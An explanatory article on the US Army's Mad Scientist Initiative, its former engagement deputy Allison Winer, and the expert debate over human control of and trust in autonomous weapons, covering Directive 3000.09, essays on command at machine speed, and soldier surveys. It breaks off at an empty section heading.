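# Allison Winer, the US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative and trust in autonomous systems

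## Who Allison Winer is and how Mad Scientist gathers ideas

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a small US Army team that collects ideas about future warfare, mostly from people outside the Army. It runs conferences, a blog, a podcast and writing contests, and presents what it collects to senior Army leaders. As its deputy director for engagement in the late 2010s, Allison Winer found and recruited contributors. The team has regularly covered robotics and artificial intelligence, so its archive includes many pieces, nearly all by people other than Winer, on how far soldiers should trust such machines and who should decide when one of them uses force.

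Most of the early history comes from GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?*, an interview with Winer and the initiative's director, Lee Grubbs, from early 2018 (it places the team's March 2017 robotics conference nearly a year earlier). The initiative first ran from 2000 to 2010 and stopped because of continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq. Its parent, Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), then the headquarters in charge of the Army's schools and doctrine, returned its attention to the longer term in 2014 and relaunched the team in 2015. The National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), an outside committee's assessment, gives a different origin. Matthew Santaspirt of Mad Scientist told the committee that the Army had set up the initiative in response to the 9/11 Commission, which blamed a lack of imagination for the country's vulnerability.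 The commission reported in 2004, so its finding cannot explain a start in 2000, though it may explain how the team later understood its purpose.

In early 2018 the team had five members, a mix of civil servants and contractors, and had held eight conferences since the relaunch. By May 2019 it sat under two headquarters, TRADOC and the new Army Futures Command, which the Army has since merged. *Army stands up Transformation and Training Command* (2025), from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which speaks for the service, reports that TRADOC closed on 26 September 2025 after more than 52 years and that Futures Command closed days later. Borgeson's *U.S. Army Transformation and Training Command activated* (2025) reports that their successor, T2COM, opened in Austin on 2 October. Mad Scientist survived the merger, and its blog now runs under T2COM's name. In June, Santaspirt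 (2026) posted an hour-long talk for T2COM's intelligence staff, *Army Mad Scientist Speaker Series featuring Ms. Clara Kaluderovic*. In October, Chauhan (2026) posted *The Evolution of the Loop*, an essay by guest writers James Giordano and Elise Annett, as the blog's post number 595.

### Winer's job and what she said about it

Winer told GovCIO Media that the team connects with experts on each topic, in the United States and sometimes abroad. She linked the Army, and the online collaboration site that hosts the initiative's community, to people and events in each field. The team invited generals, company leaders, academics and think-tank researchers who were ahead on a subject but might not know everybody they needed to know. "With intention, we build the audience from the ground up," she said. She made a point of including people who do the work in the field, and called the resulting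 audience a melting pot.

Suits (2019) interviewed Winer in May of that year for the Army News Service article *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'*. Winer said the team uses its blog and other social media for crowdsourcing, by polling readers or starting an argument among them on subjects the Army cares about. She also defended the science fiction contests, calling fiction "a kind of forecasting" that lets the Army use storytelling and historical analysis to write about what is possible. She recommended the method to businesses too.

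In both interviews, Winer talks about how to find people and get ideas out of them. She does not discuss trust in autonomous systems or the human role in decisions to kill. Suits's article mentions autonomous vehicles, but only in an opening scene that the reporter imagined, and its remark that AI needs boundaries is a finding from a conference in Austin. Neither passage gives Winer's own position on autonomy.

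Winer held her title in those years. In March 2025, Santaspirt briefed the National Academies committee as deputy director, so Winer may no longer hold the post.

### How the ideas come in

The conferences are by invitation but unclassified, so the team can stream every session, run a moderated chat beside it and leave the recordings online. In the initiative's early years, about 125 people were invited to a typical event, and an average of 500 more watched. Hosts have included Georgetown University, Georgia Tech's research institute and a NASA research centre. The format has lasted. *Army Mad Scientist Initiative advances goal to assess, analyze the operational environment* (Melling, 2024) describes a wargaming conference at Georgetown in November 2024 that drew more than 150 specialists, including hobby gamers.

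Between conferences, the team relies on guest authors and interviews. The blog published about five guest writers in its first two months. For its podcast, *The Convergence*, the team interviews one guest at length and publishes the main points as a list. One guest, Luke Miller, directs an undergraduate-run wargaming lab at the College of William and Mary.

Grubbs gave GovCIO Media an example of how a topic moves through these steps. The Army asked the team how its bases would support a war between 2030 and 2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy for bases. It invited engineers, security researchers and officials to a conference on smart cities in 2017, and put out a public call for ideas about future installations. A second conference was planned for June 2018. Grubbs expected the year-long process to produce a framework for investment in bases, and pilot projects.

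The contests reach furthest beyond the Army's usual contacts. In its flyer for the first, *Mad Scientist Science Fiction Writing Contest*, TRADOC asked for stories of up to eight pages about warfare in 2030 to 2050, with ideas "outside of what the Army is already considering". The deadline was 15 February 2017, and one winner would present at a conference and have the story made into a short video. Entries for this contest and for a second round that autumn went to Winer. The second round's topics, listed in TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Fall 2017 Call for Ideas*, included human co-evolution with AI, autonomous systems and the ethical dilemmas of future war. Contributors could send a research paper or an imaginary soldier's letter from the front. One prompt, printed in Small Wars Journal's *The Mad Scientist Initiative Kicking Off The Fall 2017 Call For Ideas*, was how the soldier of 2050 will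 interact with equipment, comrades and "autonomous capabilities". As the contact for both rounds, Winer helped put the question of soldiers and autonomous machines to the public.

Winer's closest published writing on trust in autonomous systems is a summary of the first contest, written with a colleague. Shabro and Winer (2017), in *U.S. Army TRADOC Mad Scientist Sci-Fi Stories*, report more than 150 entries from ten countries, including Russia and Ukraine, and list the recurring technologies, with drones first. Advanced AI was also common, and in the stories it was "trusted by humans", sometimes sentient, and able to control weapons and help commanders make decisions.

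That phrase describes characters in stories, so it should not be read as a forecast that soldiers will trust AI. An author who needs to move the plot along can say in half a sentence that a unit fully trusts its machine, and no one in the story has to find out whether the machine deserves it. Shabro and Winer do not say how many entries had trusted machines, or how many had machines that failed. The contest rules also favoured unorthodox ideas. The phrase does show that a number of people who entered the contest in the winter of 2016–17 found it natural to imagine trusted military AI.

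The word "forecasting" needs the same care, because a forecast in the strict sense gives an outcome a probability and can be scored afterwards. A short story gives no probability and can't be scored that way. Winer's own wording allows for this, since she refers to possible futures in the plural. Shabro and Winer go further in the 2017 summary, calling science fiction "historically predictive" and citing *Star Trek* and the video calls and smart devices that followed. But people pick such examples after the event, and without a count of the failed predictions, the examples don't show how often science fiction is right. The National Academies committee recommends science fiction as a source of scenarios, but it warns alongside its own examples that many more fictional technologies have so far come to nothing.

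The initiative held more contests. One, about fighting a near-equal enemy in 2030, drew 77 entries, about half as many as the first contest (preface to Chadwick, 2019, a semi-finalist's story in *Mad Science Fiction*).

### What the method yields

The team does not try to predict the future. Santaspirt told Suits that the Army "always talks to itself" and that Mad Scientist wants to break out of the echo chamber. It aims to offer a range of possibilities and "to be less wrong than our adversary". Sheftick (2016) reports in *'Mad scientists' consider the security environment of 2050* that General David Perkins, then TRADOC's commander, asked participants at a 2016 conference to describe the future rather than predict it. AUSA explained the theory behind this approach in a May 2016 paper. Organisations plan for events they have seen before and neglect rare ones with large effects, which the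 statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls "black swans", and outsiders are less likely to share an organisation's blind spots.

This is a good defence, but it limits what the contributions can be used to show. If the purpose is to widen the range of things the Army considers, a contribution succeeds if it is new and arguable, even if it is false, so it can't also be cited as evidence that what it describes will happen. Grubbs said that he wanted contributors who disagreed with the team, and that he was thinking of adding a regular contrarian to the blog. An archive built that way should contain contradictions, and a single essay from it has only its author's authority. The essay isn't Army policy, and it doesn't report measurements unless its author ran a study.

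The initiative's own summaries are not always this modest. In a January 2018 notice, the U.S. Army (2018) listed the themes of the previous year's conferences, nearly all in the future tense. One is that humans teamed with AI "will be the best instantiation of general intelligence" supporting commanders on the battlefield. That may prove right, but it is the view of invited specialists, not backed by any trial in which teams of soldiers and software did better than either alone. The 2016 AUSA paper reports an earlier prediction, presented as an "insight" from a 2015 conference, that the Army would use data and algorithms to recruit the soldiers of 2025 and beyond as world-class athletes. Readers can check that prediction now that 2025 has passed, but most of the initiative's material concerns 2030 or 2050 and cannot be checked yet.

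Accounts of the initiative's influence also differ. According to the January 2018 notice, the 2017 conferences helped develop the Army's Multi-Domain Battle concept and its strategy for robotics and autonomy, and informed investment in science and technology. The National Academies committee found that Mad Scientist was apparently the only Army forecasting effort to bring together a sufficiently diverse group, and that it produced thoughtful scenarios with a minimal staff. But the committee found no pipeline for turning those scenarios into real-world solutions, and its interviews indicated that the team had trouble getting them even into wargames. It saw no substantive evidence that work on the future was integrated with laboratory work anywhere in the Army.

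These accounts can both be true, since a conference can shape the language of a strategy without changing what anybody builds. The committee is more credible about what gets built because it had no stake in the initiative, and its source for the missing pipeline, Santaspirt, had every reason to say that one existed. So a vivid scenario about autonomous weapons on the Mad Scientist blog is weak evidence of what the Army will field.

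### Terms for people and autonomous machines

Writers on soldiers and autonomy use the same few terms loosely, so an imaginary example will help define them. A small armed drone flies over a road. Its software draws a box around any vehicle it classifies as an enemy military vehicle, and a soldier sees the video and the box on a tablet.

*Human-machine teaming* means that people and partly autonomous machines share the sensing, deciding or acting in a task. Here the drone searches and flags, and the soldier judges each flag. The work can be divided in other ways, and the disputes are about whether the person or the machine sets off the attack.

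If the drone cannot attack until the soldier taps "approve", the soldier is *in the loop*. If it attacks ten seconds after drawing the box unless the soldier taps "stop", the soldier is *on the loop*. If it attacks at once, or after losing its radio link, no person can intervene in time and the soldier is *out of the loop*.

The same hardware can shift from one arrangement to another mid-mission. When six boxes appear together and the soldier can examine only two before the timers run out, the soldier is on the loop for two vehicles and out of the loop for four, regardless of the arrangement in the manual. In the essay that Chauhan posted, Giordano and Annett call the general pressure "cognitive compression", in which the time between sensing and acting shrinks until a person can hardly intervene meaningfully.

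Having a person in the loop does not guarantee human control either. A soldier who approves every box within a second formally has the power to refuse but does not use it. This is why there are calls for *meaningful human control*, which requires people to keep enough knowledge, time and authority to be answerable for each use of force, though how much is enough is still disputed.

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the present situation warrants. That reliability can change even when the software doesn't. If the software flags 95 of every 100 military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 civilian ones, its accuracy depends on the mix of traffic. On a road near the front, where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 475 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so 95% of its flags are right. On a road near a town, where only 100 of the 1,000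 are military, it flags 95 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones, so only 68% of its flags are right. A soldier with calibrated trust would check the flags far more carefully near the town.

*Overreliance*, or automation bias, means accepting the machine's output when the evidence should have made the person question it. For example, the soldier's video shows a tractor pulling a hay trailer, the machine has flagged it with a box, and the soldier taps "approve". A bad outcome alone doesn't prove overreliance, because a soldier can accept a wrong flag when nothing on the screen gave reason to doubt it. In the opposite error, the soldier ignores sound flags and lets an armoured column through.

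*Brittleness* is the sharp failure of a system when conditions differ from those it was built or trained for. In the road example, only the traffic changed and the error rates stayed the same, but a brittle system's error rates rise sharply when conditions change. Software trained on summer images may find 95 of 100 military vehicles in August and only 30 of 100 after the first snow, while the confidence score beside each box hardly changes. A soldier whose trust was well calibrated in August is then badly miscalibrated in January with the same habits. Only a soldier who knows that the training images had no snow can recognize the snow as a warning.

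## Expert essays and interviews on teaming and human control

In spring 2019 the Mad Scientist team held a conference in Austin, Texas, on technologies that might disrupt the Army's plans, and a week later it posted some conclusions on its blog. One, Suits reports, was that AI and autonomy need "left and right boundaries". Soldiers use similar words for the edges of the sector in which they may fire. This leaves open whether the boundaries should limit the machine's location, targets, hours or authority, who should set them, and what the machine should do when it reaches one. Writers and speakers on the initiative's blog and podcast, and others debating the same policy, have since given quite different answers.

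### Command at machine speed

The October 2026 essay that Chauhan posted is by James Giordano and Elise Annett of the National Defense University, the Pentagon's school for senior officers and officials. It starts from the OODA loop, the fighter pilot John Boyd's account of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed.

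Earlier technology mostly gave commanders more information, but Giordano and Annett argue that AI takes part in every stage of the decision cycle. Sensors collect data constantly, software combines the data and finds patterns, predictive models inform the choice, and partly or fully autonomous systems carry it out. These stages merge into a continuous process across a network of people and machines, producing "cognitive compression" that leaves people little time to intervene. A commander who faces many such cycles at once can't attend to every decision, so the job becomes directing the systems that make the decisions.

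The weak step in Giordano and Annett's argument is their claim that decisions in heavily contested areas often need to come within seconds or less. They give no timings, and the pace surely differs by task. A gun that protects a base from rockets has seconds, but a staff choosing which bridge to bomb next week has days, and faster software doesn't by itself shorten that time. How much command has to change depends on how much of a war resembles rocket defence, which they don't estimate.

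### A review-time example

Compressing the time for decisions can limit human control. Suppose a targeting system makes 40 recommendations a minute, and a person needs 15 seconds to check one properly. One person could then check only 4 of the 40.

If the person is in the loop, 36 of the 40 recommendations the machine makes each minute have to wait. After ten minutes 360 are waiting, and clearing them would take 90 minutes even if the machine stopped. Many of the targets would have moved by then. The commander could assign ten people, working without a pause, or slow the machine to four recommendations a minute, which gives up the speed that justified buying it. Or the one person could spend a second and a half on each recommendation. The record would then show a human approval beside all 40, though nobody had properly checked any of them.

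If the person is on the loop, recommendations go ahead without waiting for approval, and 36 of the 40 each minute are never checked. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong. The machine then makes ten errors in five minutes, and a person who checks recommendations at random will catch one of them on average. The person should catch more if the machine sends them the recommendations it rates as least certain. But this works only if its confidence estimates are reliable, and a brittle system can report high confidence while it fails, as in the snow example.

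The mismatch between machine output and human capacity has also occurred in practice. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites press reports on the Gospel, Israeli software that recommends targets in Gaza to human analysts. The Israeli military often ran out of good targets in earlier conflicts, but with AI it could assemble new ones faster than it attacked them.

### SYNTHComm and the accountable commander

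Annett and Giordano's remedy is Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), which they have presented in several forms that aren't fully consistent.

*Losing the Loop*, an April 2026 essay by Annett and Giordano, sets out five levels of autonomy, from software that only makes recommendations to systems that direct themselves in complex environments. As the level rises, people exercise authority less at the moment of action and more through design and policy, and it becomes harder to attribute an act to anyone. Their version of SYNTHComm at the time had mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, model outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that auditors can read. High-risk missions would get more human involvement.

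At the review time in the example, one person can keep up with the checkpoints only if no more than one recommendation in ten crosses the threshold. If more do, the person falls behind or starts approving recommendations without looking. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much human control there is, and the April essay contains no rule for setting it.

A month later, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), the same two authors argued that requiring human approval of each lethal act is an obvious but wrong answer. By the time a person is asked to approve, they argue, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, limiting the person to the remaining options. They say that requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the software's speed. They would instead write the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints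 and weights that shape everything it does.

They express this with three functions. A(f) describes the system's behaviour, sorted by how often each part changes. The slow parts are lasting things such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to local events. W(f) gives each part a weight, and applying it to A(f) gives the resulting behaviour, S(f). In an ordinary filter this would be a multiplication, S(f) = W(f) × A(f), as when a graphic equaliser turns down the treble and leaves the bass alone. For a group of drones guarding a river crossing, "hold the crossing" and "never fire on the east bank" would be slow parts, and swerving or picking a new target would be fast ones. Near a town, W(f) might turn down the fast parts.

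It is hard to see how this would govern a weapon. Frequency measures how quickly something changes, not how grave it is. Firing at a man who has just appeared and calling off the shot because he has a child with him are both fast reactions, so a weight based on speed alone would damp both. A strike also cannot go ahead at 30%, so the system would need a further rule to turn weights into permission or refusal. The article contains no such rule, though Annett and Giordano say their group is working on fuzzy logic to represent degrees of control. They also use S(f) inconsistently, to mean the system's actual behaviour in the text and "supervisory constraints" in the caption to their diagram.

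The editor's note to the October essay promises that moral accountability will stay firmly with humans. That requires an investigator of a bad strike to be able to identify who chose the setting that allowed it and judge whether that person could have foreseen the result. Logs would help identify the person, but an engineer with no command authority, rather than the commander in the field, may have chosen the weights. Annett and Giordano extend a commander's authority to configuring constraints and validating the system, but they don't work out who approves the weights, who may change them during an operation, or who answers for them when they prove wrong. They suggest how SYNTHComm might carry out a commander's intent at machine speed, but they don't yet show how the commander would answer for the results, and they report no trial of the system.

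### Bailey's moral objection

Mark Bailey would probably object to SYNTHComm even if it worked. Bailey chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University and is an Army reservist. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an interview on Mad Scientist's podcast The Convergence, he said he did not think it moral for a machine to make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield. He cited Kant's idea that human beings are valuable in themselves and said a machine cannot appreciate that value. He also argued that killing takes a psychological toll, which sometimes holds back the worst brutality. He added that he is not a combat veteran.

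The point about psychological burden is partly a factual claim, and it could be wrong. Soldiers also feel anger and want revenge, and Bailey gave no evidence about which feelings prevail under fire. The appeal to dignity doesn't depend on such evidence, and it would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Bailey also thinks people will struggle in practice to control AI systems whose behaviour they can't explain. Anyone who fits a straight line to data can say what its slope and intercept mean, but a neural network fits a function with perhaps billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. The military buys equipment on the assumption that it will behave the same way in the same conditions, and Bailey doubts that anyone can guarantee this for AI. He wants the military to begin with low-risk work, such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts who check the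 results. One of his students has designed a readiness scale on which a system can drop back a stage when its context changes. Bailey would like a treaty on military AI but is pessimistic, because rivals have reasons to press ahead and computing power is much harder to intercept than uranium.

Bailey also separates autonomous weapons from automated ones. His coffee maker is automated because it brews at six on his instructions and doesn't choose the time itself. He puts a gun that fires at anything entering a marked "kill box" in the same class, because the commander has already made the decision. An awkward consequence is that the gun, which would shoot a medic who walked into the box, faces a lighter moral objection than software able to recognise the medic and hold fire, since the software would count as autonomous. Bailey can accept this if what matters is who makes the decision, but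 it is much harder to accept if the priority is sparing people like the medic.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy uses a different definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Bailey's kill-box gun arguably fits. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The same missile might therefore fall into either class, depending on how a unit means to use it. International talks have not produced an agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

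The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive bans no class of autonomous weapon and that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he knows the text well and also has a stake in defending it. Some autonomous weapons must pass two additional reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships are exempt.

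Horowitz and the other writers discussed below are arguing about the directive's 2023 text, which may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions instead of starting again.

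### Judgment before deployment

Horowitz argues that the human judgment that matters comes before a weapon is fired. His simplest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator switches it to automatic when more missiles arrive than a person can track. A commander authorises its use and an operator chooses the mode, so Horowitz finds human judgment at both levels even though nobody approves individual shots.

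Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where enemy jamming has cut communications. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds an aircraft without human help and can't be called back. Horowitz says the human decisions are the same as with today's radar-guided missiles, and only the seeker is smarter. He thinks an autonomous tank would be a much harder case, because it would meet a far wider range of targets and circumstances. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomy without losing accountability.

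This is persuasive for the missile, which flies briefly through airspace where nearly everything is a combat aircraft. It is less persuasive the longer a weapon searches, because what the operator knew at launch goes out of date. The Pentagon has already faced this problem. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), an Army War College study, recounts the history of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that would loiter over an area and hunt for vehicles. The weapon passed its tests, but according to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, the department's leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

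People are even harder targets because their status can change in a moment. A bomber is normally still a bomber ten minutes after launch, but a soldier may have surrendered or been wounded. Deveraux cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubts that anyone can easily program a robot to judge such contexts but concedes that in some roles the question of surrender seldom comes up. So a decision about a class of targets may come close to a decision about each one when the weapon is anti-ship or anti-aircraft, but not when the targets are infantry.

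### Meaningful human control

The US government has long opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz says this is because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the government has read the phrase too narrowly and should adopt it.

He begins by criticizing the term "the loop." Whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance. The term also sets no standard for what the person does, so an operator who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on counts as being in the loop. Finally, it directs attention to the last person in the chain. After the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the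 Navy blamed the crew, but federal safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

DiNapoli calls control meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, wants more than that. It wants a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a quick way to abort the attack. The Red Cross also requires an ability to intervene. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, requires informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but not a way to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz's missile could meet the think tank's definition but not the campaigners'. DiNapoli sides with the think tank on intervention, partly because many states already use defensive weapons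 that fire too fast for anyone to intervene.

In his scheme, people control a system by designing and testing it, by operating it, and by overseeing it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this control to that of a conductor, who keeps an orchestra together without playing every instrument. By this reasoning, nobody has to check all 40 recommendations if the system has been tested thoroughly and a supervisor sees the results and can correct it, although the corrections come only after the first wrong strikes.

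Unlike Annett and Giordano, DiNapoli considers who would be responsible for a mistake. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff gave the drone poor instructions. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its operators may be at fault.

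DiNapoli's last example supports having a person involved at the moment of attack, which his definition of meaningful control doesn't require. In the example, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a city and lawfully fires when few civilians are near. One block later there would have been none, and DiNapoli suggests that a person might have waited. But the drone had good designers and did what they intended, so under his definition people could have had meaningful control of it.

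His standard would still cover more than Directive 3000.09, because it applies to software that finds targets as well as weapons that hit them. At an Army exercise in 2020, one system gathered and enriched sensor data, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. DiNapoli cites Michael Meier, then a senior Army adviser on the law of war, who pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system. The directive therefore doesn't cover them, though together they carry out most of the tasks that come before a shot.

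### Deveraux's principles for using the weapons

Deveraux agrees with Horowitz that the important judgment comes early, but thinks the directive doesn't tell commanders what it consists of. It covers development in detail and says little about use. The word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. He proposes rules under four headings, and they come closer than anything else here to the boundaries that the Austin conference asked for:

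- **Certification.** Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions, and one Army centre would be in charge of doctrine and training.
- **Authority.** The riskiest systems, which search deep in enemy territory, would need approval from a division or joint task force. Brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** Staffs would fill in a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the time a weapon may run without human contact. Early rules might forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones.
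- **Accountability.** Units would investigate every unintended attack and report it, perhaps to a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

Deveraux would count a lawful attack as appropriate human judgment if a trained and certified staff planned it through this process. The proposal gives commanders something definite to do and investigators something to check. His broader claim, that people always control these weapons because they design them and assign their missions, is much less useful. He wants to redefine the loop so that every weapon counts as under human control, which wouldn't help anyone choose between weapons.

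Deveraux also expects that, as the technology advances, the directive's demand for systems that people can explain may have to give way to audits after the event. Those investigations would then matter a great deal, and some would find no one at fault. A certified operator could follow the whole checklist, under a commander with the right authority, and the weapon could still hit a school bus because it had never encountered one painted that colour. Deveraux says that a commander or operator needn't lose their job over an unintended attack, which seems fair to them. His framework would help the Army learn from the mistake, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, should answer for the deaths.

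## What soldier surveys, exercises and games show about trust and overreliance

DiNapoli's supervisor, Deveraux's certified operator and the person at Annett and Giordano's checkpoint all have to notice when a machine is wrong. Essays can't establish whether soldiers would notice, because that is a question about behaviour. Mad Scientist has published a relevant forecast and game, Army weapons engineers have surveyed soldiers, and political scientists have run experiments on cadets and the public.

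### A forecast about Gen Z

In September 2023 the Mad Scientist blog published "Gen Z is Likely to Build Trusting Relationships with AI", in which Colonel Derek Baird gave a 55–70% chance that Generation Z would trust AI more than earlier generations do and so use it more. He reasoned that its members grew up with information always at hand and fit new technology easily into their lives. In an editor's note, which an investment blog reposted in *The U.S. Army's Mad Scientist Lab Looks At The Issue Of Trust* (2023), the Mad Scientist team treats this as also a weakness. If recruits depend on AI, an enemy could influence them by tampering with software updates or planting false examples in the data the software learns from.

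The post is an excerpt from a student project at the Army War College, which Flott, Baird and colleagues (2023) completed in four months for the Army's intelligence chief. Baird worked from published sources and used ChatGPT and three other AI tools to help build a framework and find references, which he then checked. His percentage is an estimate rather than a measurement, and he rated his confidence in it as moderate. The team took its probability phrases from the intelligence agencies' standard scale, and elsewhere in the report "likely" means 55–80%.

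Later evidence points the other way. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, showed a simulated chatbot to 1,530 American adults from four generations. Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, gave it lower trust ratings and thought its answers less accurate. The participants were civilians judging one system, and people may use a tool every day that they rate poorly, so Baird could still be right about use. But on trust itself, measured ratings should count for more than a forecast. Readiness to check an answer also depended on the subject. Baby Boomers were more likely to verify the chatbot's answers about medication, and Gen Z its answers about cooking. A generation's average trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular analyst will check a particular answer.

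### The Autonomy Dial

An entry in one of Mad Scientist's contests deals with what reliance might do to the analyst. Hernandez, Sousa Pereira and colleagues, in *The Autonomy Dial*, three students at the University of Notre Dame and an Air Force officer, built a game in which the player is a military intelligence analyst with a fictional AI tool called ARTEMIS. Before each of five scenarios, spread over an eight-month deployment, the player sets a dial to one of four levels:

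| Level | What ARTEMIS does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Works from raw data |
| Human-Led | Organises the data | Does the analysis |
| AI-Led | Analyses and recommends | Approves |
| Full AI | Handles everything | Supervises |

The analyst is in the loop in AI-Led and on the loop in Full AI, although ARTEMIS produces assessments and plans and doesn't fire anything. During play the analyst sees two scores, Mission Output and Commander's Approval. The game reveals a third, Cognitive Readiness, only at the end, with a graph of how it changed over the deployment.

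The hidden score illustrates the incentives well. A unit that counts reports and watches the commander's mood will turn the dial up, and nobody will notice that analysts are losing the ability to work without the machine until it fails. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that operators should be able to adjust the level of autonomy, that systems should keep users mentally fit, and that units should plan for the technology to break.

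But the designers decided how each setting affects readiness, and players don't see the formula. Suppose it subtracts ten readiness points for each scenario played on Full AI. Someone who chooses that setting five times loses 50 points. If the designers had assumed that analysts would use the time they saved to train, they could have added ten points instead, and the same five choices would have improved readiness. Either result would reflect the designers' beliefs about analysts. To turn the game into an experiment, the designers could assign players to different settings, then switch ARTEMIS off and compare how well each group analysed new data alone.

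### What soldiers told the Armaments Center

The Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, which develops weapons, has asked soldiers directly. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected answers between December 2023 and September 2024, partly online and partly in person after exercises. Most respondents were American. The team used four questionnaires:

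- 88 people answered 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons.
- 140 people rated their agreement with ten statements about robots on the battlefield, armed or not.
- 22 people stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, for three kinds of target (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) and at several phases between finding a target and attacking it.
- Ten people answered a similar pilot questionnaire about two rules of engagement, "weapons tight", which restricts fire to targets identified as hostile, and the looser "weapons free".

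The four groups probably overlap, since the team gives its total as "over 130 Soldiers", so they shouldn't be added up to 260.

Respondents' opinions on lethal autonomy ranged from never using it to letting the AI identify, target and attack. They were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and target detection. They expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal and save soldiers' lives, but did not regard the weapons as teammates. Many of their doubts, such as those about bad weather and flat batteries, would apply to any equipment. They also doubted that the systems could adapt to unexpected situations, a weakness known as brittleness.

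This fits other work on attitudes. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that service members questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in an imagined war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and whether regulators oversaw it. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of conference slides, reports that soldiers wanted joysticks and emergency stops and were sceptical of voice commands amid the noise of battle. One asked the engineers to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The soldiers also wanted control over lethal force, as long as this wasn't burdensome.

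When asked about specific targets and phases, soldiers wanted the AI to report at least 60% confidence before they acted, and the average was 70–80%. In the open answers, they wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%, with no chance of friendly fire. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if an AI's confidence figures are accurate, a soldier who acts whenever it reports 75% will be wrong one time in four.

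One explanation is that "acting" covered different things. A soldier might turn a camera towards a possible vehicle at 60% confidence but refuse to fire on a person below 95%. The third questionnaire could have shown this, but Mezzacappa and colleagues published only figures pooled across targets and phases. The average of 70–80% therefore doesn't show what confidence level soldiers would want before killing someone.

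The groups were also small, as the team warns. Suppose the answers of the 22 soldiers averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even if the Army had picked them at random, the average among all soldiers could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. With the ten soldiers in the pilot, the range would be about 61% to 89%. The soldiers also weren't picked at random, and people who attend weapons exercises and agree to fill in forms may be more interested in new equipment than other soldiers.

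Soldiers who state a threshold are also guessing how they would behave, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A soldier who writes "90%" at a table after an exercise may accept a 60% alarm when a vehicle is driving at the platoon, or ignore a 95% one after a morning of false alarms. Mezzacappa and colleagues want future questions to follow hands-on use of a particular weapon, so that the answers depend less on speculation. The soldiers seem to agree, since the decision-makers among them most wanted direct experience of a system in varied and adverse conditions, followed by reports from soldiers who had that experience. They also wanted tests by disinterested outsiders.

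### Trust ratings from six events

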